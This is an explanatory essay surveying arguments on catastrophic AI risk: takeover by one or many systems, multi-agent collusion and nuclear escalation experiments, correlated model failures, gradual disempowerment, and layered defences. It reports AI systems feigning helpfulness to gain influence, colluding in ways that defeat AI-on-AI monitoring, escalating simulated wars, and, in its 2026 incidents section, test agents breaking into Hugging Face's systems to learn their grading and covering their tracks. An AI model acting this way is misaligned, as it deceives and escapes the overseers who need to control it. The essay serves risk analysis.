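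Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider whether an intelligence explosion would rescue the third premise. They reply that an explosion would make it harder for people to keep control of their systems, so no country could count on having a decisive advantage at the end. This is a good argument against racing, but it offers little reassurance about AI risk, because if people lose control of the leading system, that system might have the decisive advantage itself, as the single-system argument predicts.

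Yudkowsky and Soares argue, more radically, that they can do without the third premise. They consider it a "hard call" whether one AI would dominate, but argue that several superintelligent systems could inspect each other's workings, or jointly build a successor that they all trusted, and leave humanity out of the deal. Respecting each other's property would give these systems no reason to respect ours, just as a farmer who respects other people's property still takes eggs from a hen.

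In the numerical example, they would raise the risk without a dominant system from 20% to nearly 90%, so the total would be about 90% whether or not one system was likely to dominate. The third premise would still matter to the remedy, because even if many misaligned systems are as dangerous as one, a single aligned system among them can't simply take charge. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if developers could make one AI in ten good, the good ones might bargain for a tenth of the universe on humanity's behalf, but they don't think developers can do even that.

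### Why alignment might not be sufficient

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a system aligned if it acts as its users or designers intend. They argue that alignment in this sense removes only one of five catastrophic dangers, takeover by a misaligned system. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. A small group could still use an aligned system to dominate the world, or a country could start a war to stop a rival from getting one. Smaller disruptions caused by AI could weaken society until it collapsed. Competition could also gradually disempower humanity, even if each system did what its users asked.

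Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe these dangers as independent and say that rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. That seems too strong. A small group would need a decisive advantage to dominate the world, and a preventive war requires governments to believe that a rival is about to gain one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such an advantage would be easy to get. Someone who agreed with them would have to lower their estimate of the risk of world domination, but not necessarily of preventive war, since countries can go to war over a mistaken belief. The other two dangers, the collapse and the gradual loss of power, don't depend on a decisive advantage.

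Solving alignment in one laboratory wouldn't align everyone's systems. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) points out that a huge variety of developers would have to adopt the method. They are more likely to do so if it has a low "alignment tax", meaning it adds little to training costs and barely reduces performance. If each of 20 developers independently had a 95% chance of adopting it, the chance that all of them would is only about 36%. Somebody would also have to detect the misaligned systems that remained. *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (Friederich and Dung, 2026) objects more generally to treating alignment as a mainly technical problem with a yes-or-no answer.

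Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, goes further and argues that the danger may not lie in any particular system. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch compares society to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade one member not to go. Critch thinks competition between companies or countries could lead to human extinction in the same way, so that aligning or shutting down one system would make little difference.

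Critch's main example doesn't quite show that aligned systems could cause a catastrophe. In it, automated companies trade with one another until they no longer need people, and eventually use up resources people need to live. But Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque products of their training and turn out to be misaligned with human survival. A sceptic can fairly call this an ordinary alignment failure that happens to involve many companies.

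People could also lose control without that failure. Suppose a company's AI chief executive does whatever the board asks, and the board asks it to stop consulting them because rival companies are making decisions faster. Every board might prefer that all companies slowed down, but any company that did so alone would risk falling behind. Each AI obeys its instructions, yet people end up with less control than any of them wanted. An argument that this leads to extinction needs several more steps, including a reason why obedient systems would fail to warn the boards or help them reach an agreement. Critch regards aligning individual systems and reducing competitive pressure as complementary, and thinks both are arguably necessary.

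Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that a group of aligned systems need not itself be aligned. Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow the written principles behind Anthropic's Claude. Organisations of several AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents, but their solutions did worse on ethical criteria. In a study by De Marzo and colleagues, pressure to conform could push a population of agents towards the opposite of the opinion each would hold by default.

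Großmann acknowledges that none of these studies showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. In the De Marzo study, "aligned" meant only that an agent stuck to its default opinion. The experiments are good evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss problems in a group, but much weaker evidence that systems with thoroughly good goals would cause a catastrophe together.

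Even a well-aligned system may occasionally fail, and with enough use, a very low failure rate can still produce many failures. If the system fails once in ten million uses and people use it a billion times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. Most of these failures would presumably be harmless, so they don't by themselves make a catastrophe likely.

Some of this dispute is about the meaning of "alignment". If an aligned system is one that does what its user wants, alignment clearly isn't sufficient, because the user might want to conquer the world. If every catastrophe counts as proof of misalignment, alignment is sufficient by definition, and the claim is uninformative. Großmann therefore recommends fixing the target in advance and judging a system by what could be known when it acted. By that standard, an aligned system could still contribute to a disaster that nobody foresaw.

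### Could an aligned superintelligence restrain the others?

The main reply to these critics is that a sufficiently powerful aligned system could deal with the remaining dangers itself. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligence. Any singleton could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent states may be unable to solve. The boards in the example above would no longer have to choose between falling behind and giving up control, because the singleton could slow them all down at once.

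Such a system wouldn't have to run everybody's life. Bostrom suggests it could enforce a few background conditions and otherwise be almost undetectable. A participant in Grace's discussion imagined one that let human history continue normally but sabotaged or contained dangerous AI projects, possibly by interfering only with their hardware.

This reply works only if the third premise is true. An aligned system that is only as strong as its rivals can't force them to behave, although several aligned systems might agree on common rules and enforce them together. If no misaligned system could dominate the world, then no aligned system could protect it alone either. A singleton would also come too late to prevent a war that other countries started to stop it from forming.

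Critics ask who would direct the system. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, lists "human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence" alongside takeover by AI. A system that faithfully obeys its owner is safe only if the owner is, and better alignment could even increase the danger, because people who want power have more use for a system they can rely on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, citing their own work on the tradeoff between misalignment and misuse, note that learning that a misaligned takeover was unrealistic might raise the probability of catastrophic misuse. In the numerical example, if the chance of catastrophe under an aligned but dominant system were 30% instead of 5%, perfect alignment would leave a total risk of nearly 30% instead of 6%.

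Developers could try to avoid the problem by aligning the system with humanity's interests instead of its owner's wishes. But if they got those interests wrong, a system strong enough to resist its owners could also resist correction.

Bostrom recognised that a singleton would put "all the eggs" in one basket. When one country goes badly wrong today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to better societies elsewhere. None of these remedies would work under a bad singleton, which might also last forever. Bostrom's partial answer was that a good singleton could preserve a variety of societies. That would guard against some mistakes, but it assumes that the singleton is good. Bostrom still thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

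Yudkowsky and Soares think this argument skips an earlier problem. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, they answer "No", because current methods don't produce AI systems that do what their operators intend. Until that changes, they see no benefit in having better people in charge of the leading project.

The table compares the single-system view with the many-actor view of Critch, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and Großmann. The two views differ most on cases where alignment succeeds.

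| | Misaligned | Aligned with users or designers |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant system | Single-system view: catastrophe is almost certain, and nobody else's system can prevent it. Many-actor view: this would be catastrophic, but a large enough lead may be hard to get. | Single-system view: the system can stop dangerous rivals, so the world is safe if its goals are good. Many-actor view: the outcome depends on who directs it, and on whether rivals go to war first. |
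| Many powerful systems | Single-system view: catastrophe is still very likely, because the systems can make deals that leave humans out. Many-actor view: competition makes catastrophe more likely, and fixing one system may not help. | Single-system view: good systems could bargain for humanity, but arms races may continue until they form a singleton. Many-actor view: misuse, war and gradual disempowerment could still cause a catastrophe. |

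## How could many systems cause a catastrophe that none would cause alone?

Several AI systems together might cause a catastrophe even if none could alone. Agents may interfere with each other, or cooperate when they shouldn't. Copies of one model share its flaws, so they may all fail at once. A dangerous capability may spread until it reaches somebody willing to use it, or people may hand over control little by little until they can't take it back. Researchers have run experiments on interacting agents and shared flaws, but concerns about wide access and gradual loss of control rest mostly on argument and historical comparison.

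### When AI agents interact

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a group of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete, as when two sellers keep prices high.

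Miscoordination can happen even when each agent performs well alone. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on American driving rules, under which drivers move to the right to let an ambulance pass. They trained another on Indian rules, under which drivers move to the left. When simulated together, the two models failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing a goal that clashes with other people's.

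Agents on the same team can also leave safety to each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. Each had to write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the team's software had a detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's.

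The manager had divided the job into eight parts, and the programmers mostly kept to their own parts. They were less likely than a single agent to check the finished program for dangerous results, and when they noticed a problem, they were more likely to ignore it or treat it as somebody else's responsibility. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and give one programmer the authority to fix any part of the program.

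The size of this gap varies by model and task, so a small gap on one task doesn't guarantee a small gap on another. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on the sepsis task but the smallest on another. An earlier paper that Großmann cites, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found a clear gap with Claude Opus 4.1. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in two of three settings, and OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap.

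In conflict, each agent may serve its own user well and still leave everybody worse off. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 people who used language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to play games with strangers. Each person had a model write either a selfish or a public-spirited strategy. After each round of games, people tended to copy the choices of somebody who had earned more. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations, once with groups of four and once with groups of 64.

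In one game, each player has one unit per turn and can either keep it or contribute it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players. If everybody contributes, each player gets two units, and if nobody does, each gets one. But a player earns more by keeping the unit, whatever the others do. On a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%), groups of four scored 65% and groups of 64 scored 4%. The score also fell from 57% to 23% in a game about paying to avert a disaster, and from 91% to 15% in one about sharing a resource that could run out.

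Part of this fall comes from the rules of the games. In the contribution game, a player gets back half of each contributed unit in a group of four but only a thirty-second of it in a group of 64, so a player, whether human or machine, gains more by being selfish in the larger group. The agents also couldn't talk, build a reputation or punish cheats, as people often do to solve such problems. Willis and colleagues treat the results as signs of risk, not precise predictions.

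The stakes are highest in war. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each model used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of the crises it played. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side back down. Even when losing, the models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged from a minor gesture to surrender.

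Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, only once deliberately. In the other two cases, a rule that simulated accidents replaced GPT-5.2's choice with a more aggressive one. GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wide nuclear campaign in the other, so a single accident was enough to turn an extreme crisis into an all-out war that neither side had chosen.

Models' single decisions look less alarming than their play in Payne's games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 responses from eight models asked for one-off recommendations on nuclear policy. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons 8% to 23% of the time, and no model recommended actually using them more than 1.9% of the time. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. Sixteen independent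 decisions, each with a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, would lead to nuclear use in about 26% of games, compared with 64% of Payne's. The back-and-forth of a crisis may explain the difference, but so may the different models and scenarios.

A reassuring test result would not guarantee much, because a model gave the same answer in all five attempts on only 43% of Jensen and colleagues' crisis prompts. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two leaders who both rely on AI advice are therefore more likely to escalate against each other than an AI is to launch nuclear weapons on its own.

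Most experiments on collusion concern prices. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), pricing agents that could talk to each other coordinated on higher prices without being told to. There is also some evidence from real markets. Hammond and colleagues report that after German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% where two stations competed.

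Collusion may be easy to disrupt. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two similar agents kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit, to 7% when one had less data, and to 3% when five agents competed. But a larger and a smaller version of the same model still sustained a 21% markup, with the larger leading and the smaller following. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes that few studies have observed agents trading with one another in a live market.

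Collusion could contribute to a catastrophe, not just raise petrol prices, because many plans for keeping AI safe use one system to check another. Hammond and colleagues warn that such plans could fail if the two cooperated. Communication helps drivers avoid crashes, but it can also make collusion easier. In a simulated auction described in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, sellers colluded much more when they could send each other messages.

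These experiments involve small or imaginary stakes, and some of them found simple remedies. Real markets have remedies too. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which Hammond and colleagues cite, automated trading helped make American share prices plunge within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and most of the loss was gone within about half an hour. The pause worked because it was already built into the market and everyone had to obey it. No one has comparable authority over two countries whose AI systems are escalating a conflict, so interaction between AI systems is most dangerous where events move quickly and nobody has the authority to stop them.

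### Shared flaws

In the earlier examples with ten developers, a single failure was enough for a catastrophe, so shared flaws made a catastrophe less likely as long as each developer's own risk stayed the same. If a catastrophe requires many failures at once, shared flaws make it more likely. Suppose a country has ten regional power grids, each run by software with a 1% chance of failing during a heatwave. The country can cope if one fails, but not if all ten do. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten happen is one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten grids run the same model with the same flaw, the chance can be as high as 1%.

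Something still has to set off the flaw everywhere at about the same time. The trigger could be a faulty update, an unusual event like the heatwave, or an attacker who has found a trick that works on every copy. Even then, the failure would be catastrophic only if no people or different software were ready to take over.

Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair answered wrongly. In a set of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. In another set, of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Using several suppliers may therefore give less protection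 as models improve.

AI models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. These figures are less reliable because some of the answers had probably leaked into the models' training data.

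A company that asks ten copies of a model whether a plan is safe gets little more than one independent opinion, because their errors tend to coincide. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents running the same model had an average correlation of about 0.68, so ten agents were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The usual formula is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of agents and r is the correlation. The result can never exceed 1 ÷ r, so at this correlation even a million copies would be equivalent to only about 1.5 forecasters.

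Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 employers interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of them were presumably unsuited to the job. But when one model wrongly rejects an applicant, the other employers' models are likely to reject them too.

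Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, objects that it is hard to tell how much agreement is too much, because models will also fail together on difficult questions. Suppose two models always get the easy half of the questions right, and each has an independent 50% chance of getting a hard one right. Each model is wrong a quarter of the time, so multiplying their error rates suggests that both will be wrong on about 6% of questions. They are actually both wrong on 12.5%, even though they share no flaw.

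AI systems can fail together because a situation is too hard for all of them, so correlated failures are not always a sign of a shared flaw. This explanation applies less well to Kim and colleagues' measure, because difficulty alone doesn't explain why two models choose the same wrong answer, although a tempting wrong answer might. The cause makes little difference to the victims of a blackout, but it affects the remedy, since replacing some of the models with different ones helps only if the original models share a flaw. Exam questions are also very different from power grids, which have engineers, backups and manual controls. Shared flaws become much more dangerous if operators remove those backups because the AI has worked well for years.

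### Wide access to dangerous capabilities

Some catastrophes need only one person with the means and the will to cause them. In a 2019 paper on what he called the vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example was "easy nukes", nuclear bombs that anybody could make at home. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but physicists could not have known this before they worked out the details. Bostrom argued that if the bombs had been easy to make, civilisation might not have survived.

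Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, and no dependable authority can solve global problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom claimed that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis was false, but he did not claim to have proved it.

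AI could be a black ball if it made it easy for people who want to kill millions to get the skill they lack. Suppose that one person in ten million would kill millions of others if they had the means, and would succeed. The chance that at least one person does so rises as more people get the means, even if nobody becomes more violent and no AI system becomes any worse. It is about 0.01% if 1,000 people have the means, about 10% if a million do, and almost 100% if 100 million do.

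Partial measures help less when access is this wide. If better screening or policing stopped nine out of ten would-be killers, the risk with a million users would fall from about 10% to 1%. With 100 million users it would fall only to 63%, because on average one would-be killer would remain.

Open-weight models make access especially hard to control. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Users can train the model further to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't see what they do with it or take it back. A company that keeps its model closed, on its own servers, can at least block suspicious users and fix weaknesses as it finds them. Kim and colleagues report that by 2025 one leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, listed more than 2,000 open-weight models. If open-weight models keep catching up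 with closed ones, safeguards that exist only in closed models will delay access to dangerous capabilities but not prevent it.

Access to several safe models can also be dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues cite research by Jones and others in which attackers combined two models to complete harmful tasks that neither could reliably do alone. An attacker can break a harmful project into innocent-looking questions, put the difficult ones to a capable model that would have refused the whole project, and give the rest to a weaker model with fewer safeguards. Each developer could then test its own model and find nothing wrong, even though the model had supplied part of the attack.

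But something other than a lack of instructions and skill may hold most would-be attackers back. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a desire to kill on a large scale. Its attempts to make biological weapons failed, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed 13 people, far short of a global catastrophe. If only 1% of determined attackers succeeded, the risk in the example with 100 million users would fall from almost 100% to about 10%.

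Aum Shinrikyo's failure is less reassuring if it came from scientific mistakes, which a good AI adviser might have corrected. If the obstacles were equipment, secrecy and quarrels within the group, advice would have helped less. Wide access to AI also helps the people who develop vaccines and repair software, so the risk depends on the strength of society's defences as well as the number of people with the means to cause harm.

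### Gradual loss of control

People could lose control of their future through a long series of decisions that each seemed sensible, without any attack or sudden failure. Paul Christiano gave an influential account of this in *What failure looks like* (2019). AI is easiest to train for goals that people can measure, and these are often poor substitutes for what they care about. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce reported crime and get fewer reports instead of fewer crimes. As AI systems run more of society, the measured results keep improving but reflect real conditions less and less. People find this increasingly hard to notice because their information comes from the same systems.

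The second part of Christiano's essay describes a more violent outcome. Training rewards helpful behavior, so it may happen to produce systems that are helpful in order to gain influence. Such systems could behave well for years. Then, once society could no longer manage without them, a war, a natural disaster or a wave of AI failures might give many of them a reason to stop cooperating at the same time. In this scenario, a gradual loss of control makes it possible for a flaw shared by many systems to cause a catastrophe.

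In Critch's scenario, automated companies trade with one another until they no longer need people. This process might be hard to stop halfway, because once automated mines, power stations, factories and transport firms supply each other, they can keep going without human workers or customers. To stop it, people would have to change the rules for all the companies together, and by then people might depend on those companies for food and electricity.

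In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event, which may itself be modest, causes a collapse from which it can't recover. For example, years of AI-generated fraud, propaganda and job losses might weaken a society's press, banks and hospitals so much that it collapses after a cyberattack it could otherwise have survived.

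Ord, by contrast, thinks of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. The two views differ partly in how they describe the same thing, since an accumulative catastrophe also has a final event. But someone who looks only at that event may miss most of the opportunities to prevent it. Accumulative risk also differs from gradual disempowerment, which need not involve a collapse and could happen while the economy keeps growing.

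*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the most detailed account of how people might lose influence in this way. It argues that institutions serve people's interests partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without human work. This dependence on human work is easy to overlook because it has always existed. If AI does the work instead, institutions will lose that reason to serve people, and people will also find it harder to steer them deliberately.

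People influence the economy mainly by earning and spending money. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and that the share of income going to workers has stayed near 60% for more than a century. If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human workers and managers will lose business to those that don't. Wages will then fall as a share of the economy, and a smaller share of production will go towards what people want. Strikes and boycotts will lose their force once companies no longer need human workers and sell mostly to other automated companies.

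People might still grow richer in absolute terms, through shares or government payments, while having less and less influence over the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread AI use causes unemployment that leaves people unable to meet their basic needs. Relative disempowerment leads to absolute disempowerment only if neither ownership nor redistribution gives people enough of what the machines produce.

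Culture has also depended on people, because ideas needed human minds to spread. A belief that destroyed the communities that held it therefore tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and discuss ideas, and could in time do so largely among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Sydney became famous, entered the text on which developers trained later models, and is now easy to bring out in models from other companies. It spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily. Sydney did little harm, but a more harmful set of ideas could spread in the same way, even if it was ruining the people who encountered it.

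The state needs people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that ruins its citizens loses revenue, and one that orders atrocities risks refusal or a coup. If taxes come mainly from AI companies, and machines do the policing and fighting, a government loses much less by ignoring its citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to draft laws and explain what they mean.

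The best historical evidence for this part of the argument comes from "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income instead of taxes and tend to be less accountable to their people. Norway, however, has enormous oil revenues and is a healthy democracy, probably in part because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Countries with good institutions might get through the arrival of AI in a similar way, but a fully automated state would not need people to serve in its army, as rentier states still do.

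### Would people notice and change course?

One objection is that people would easily notice this decline and could reverse it. Mass unemployment is hard to hide, and voters could tax AI companies or ban AI from certain jobs long before they lost the power to do so. Even a badly governed world might recover after a century, in which case the decline would not be an existential catastrophe.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that the institutions people might use to protect themselves are all under the same pressure. Suppose a government responds to unemployment by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. This would solve the immediate problem, but citizens would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would have less reason to listen to them once they no longer supported it through their taxes. Companies that profit from AI could also spend some of their profits on lobbying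 and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

Even people who see the problem might be unable to act on it. Countries, like the company boards described earlier, could each be afraid to slow down alone. The decline might also be hard to recognize, since relative disempowerment could come with fast growth, less crime and better medicine. By the time conditions became bad enough to unite people against it, strikes, protests and refusals to obey orders might no longer work.

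These replies show that a decline could become irreversible, but not that it probably would. The tobacco example also supports the other side, because governments eventually restricted smoking and smoking rates fell in many countries. Different AI systems might also keep each other in check. If an AI-run factory poisoned a river, a newspaper's AI could expose it and a regulator's AI could draft a new rule, but this would work only while people could still make the factory obey the rule. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. If large numbers of people lost their jobs and security, unrest or new laws might well interrupt it.

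The objection is right about the early stages. If people have lost much of their influence but still control the army, the police and the food supply, they can change course, so this is not yet an existential catastrophe. It would become one if they permanently lost that ability. The moment when that happens may not be obvious, because each step towards automation would look much like the one before. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, to give people some warning while they can still act. They admit that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

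## Could society's defences keep the total risk small?

Most of the scenarios so far assume that a dangerous AI system, or a dangerous person using one, meets little effective resistance. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect considerable resistance. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge of them. They argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous, that power depends on more than intelligence, and that the best protection lies outside the AI model. They give no probability of catastrophe because they think nobody has a sound basis for one, but if they are right on all three points, the total risk should be low.

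### AI as a normal technology

A company can release a new model overnight, but other firms then have to build products with it, and people have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

Adoption is slowest where errors do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew. Slow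 adoption is itself a safeguard, because a system that takes instructions too literally would probably make noticeable mistakes in a shop or an office long before anyone let it run a power grid.

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools. AI is another tool, so a rogue system would face people who have AI too. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Even where AI is more capable, its owners can restrict it, for instance by giving it only the files it needs and making its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to stop AI from gaining power. Supporters of the single-system argument doubt that anyone could keep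 power from a very capable system, so they try to give it the right goals.

One argument for defences outside the model is that the purpose of a model's work often can't be determined from the request. A persuasive email, for example, could be marketing or fraud. Email filters and browser warnings stop fraud whoever wrote the message, and suppliers who screen orders for dangerous materials can stop a bioweapon whichever model helped to design it. These defences matter for the total risk because they cover every developer's models, including those that are published or stolen. Many of them would also hinder a misaligned system, which would have to break into the same computers and order the same materials as a human attacker would.

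Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. That is a large gap in any argument about the total risk, because war is one of the more plausible ways that hundreds of millions of people could die.

### Why several layers are much safer than one

Suppose someone tries to use AI to start a pandemic. The developer may block the account, a DNA supplier may refuse the order, the police may notice, the virus may not work, and health authorities may contain the outbreak. If each layer independently stops 90% of the attempts that reach it, the chance that an attempt gets past all five is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000, compared with one in ten for a single layer.

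None of the five layers has to be especially good, because an attacker must get past all of them. A long record of failures in single layers, such as users tricking models into giving forbidden answers, is therefore weak evidence of how often a catastrophe would follow. Even a sixth layer that stopped only half of the attempts reaching it would be worth having, since it would halve the remaining risk.

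### Would smaller disasters come first?

Some precedents support forecasters who expect smaller disasters to prompt protective rules in time. After the flash crash of 2010, new rules limited automated trading. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to Cruise, a self-driving car company that expanded aggressively, had a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, and fell behind after losing its licence.

Such warnings protect society only if they come before a catastrophe. Suppose that each year AI has a 10% chance of causing a smaller disaster and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If nobody learns from the smaller disasters, the chance of a catastrophe over 25 years is 22%. If the first one leads to rules that cut the yearly risk of catastrophe to 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10%. Most of the remaining risk is that a catastrophe happens before any warning, so even rules that removed all risk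 after the first smaller disaster would leave the chance close to 9%.

People also have to know what caused the harm. When a car crashes, investigators can usually find the fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms have done and regulators have been slow to act. The warning argument works well for accidents and attacks but poorly for gradual disempowerment, which might never produce an event to investigate.

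### Is it physically hard to kill so many people?

In their 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that one species drives another to extinction by competing for the same resources, hunting it, or changing the environment, and that AI could do none of these by itself. It relies on people to mine metals, make chips, run power stations and lay cables, so a superintelligence that killed everyone would soon break down. It could do without people only if machines ran that whole supply chain, and people would see this coming years ahead and have many chances to stop it. An AI in control of weapons of mass destruction could kill a great many people, but governments would first have to build such weapons and hand them over.

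This is a good argument against sudden extinction by a calculating machine. It is less useful against catastrophes short of extinction, and Richards and colleagues accept that people could cause mass death by misusing quite limited AI. A terrorist doesn't need to keep the power stations running, and a virus could kill a tenth of humanity without reaching every remote island. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people with no intelligence directing it.

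Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that risk depends on exposure and vulnerability as well as on the hazard, and that in most stories of extinction the direct hazard is a virus or a nuclear weapon. Benthall argues that if someone could design a "supervirus" with AI, someone would probably design one later without it, so the world should invest in public health either way. The advice is sensible, but the argument understates what AI might add. If designing the virus without AI took a few more years, that could be long enough to build the defences, and a virus that only a handful of experts could make is much less dangerous than one that thousands of people could make.

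### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 the theory was tested by events that Narayanan and Kapoor had not expected. Hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, to find out how they would be graded. More incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic came to light over the following weeks.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, conceded that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to what could go wrong before release, and had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. The second mistake does the most damage to their original case, because cautious customers protect the world only from systems that companies are trying to sell, and these agents were still in testing. They think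 existing security methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. So one of the world's leading AI companies lacked an available layer of defence, and a risk estimate that assumed it was there would have been too low.

Kapoor and Narayanan think the same events support the warning argument. The agents did little serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, and the heads of rival companies endorsed the call.

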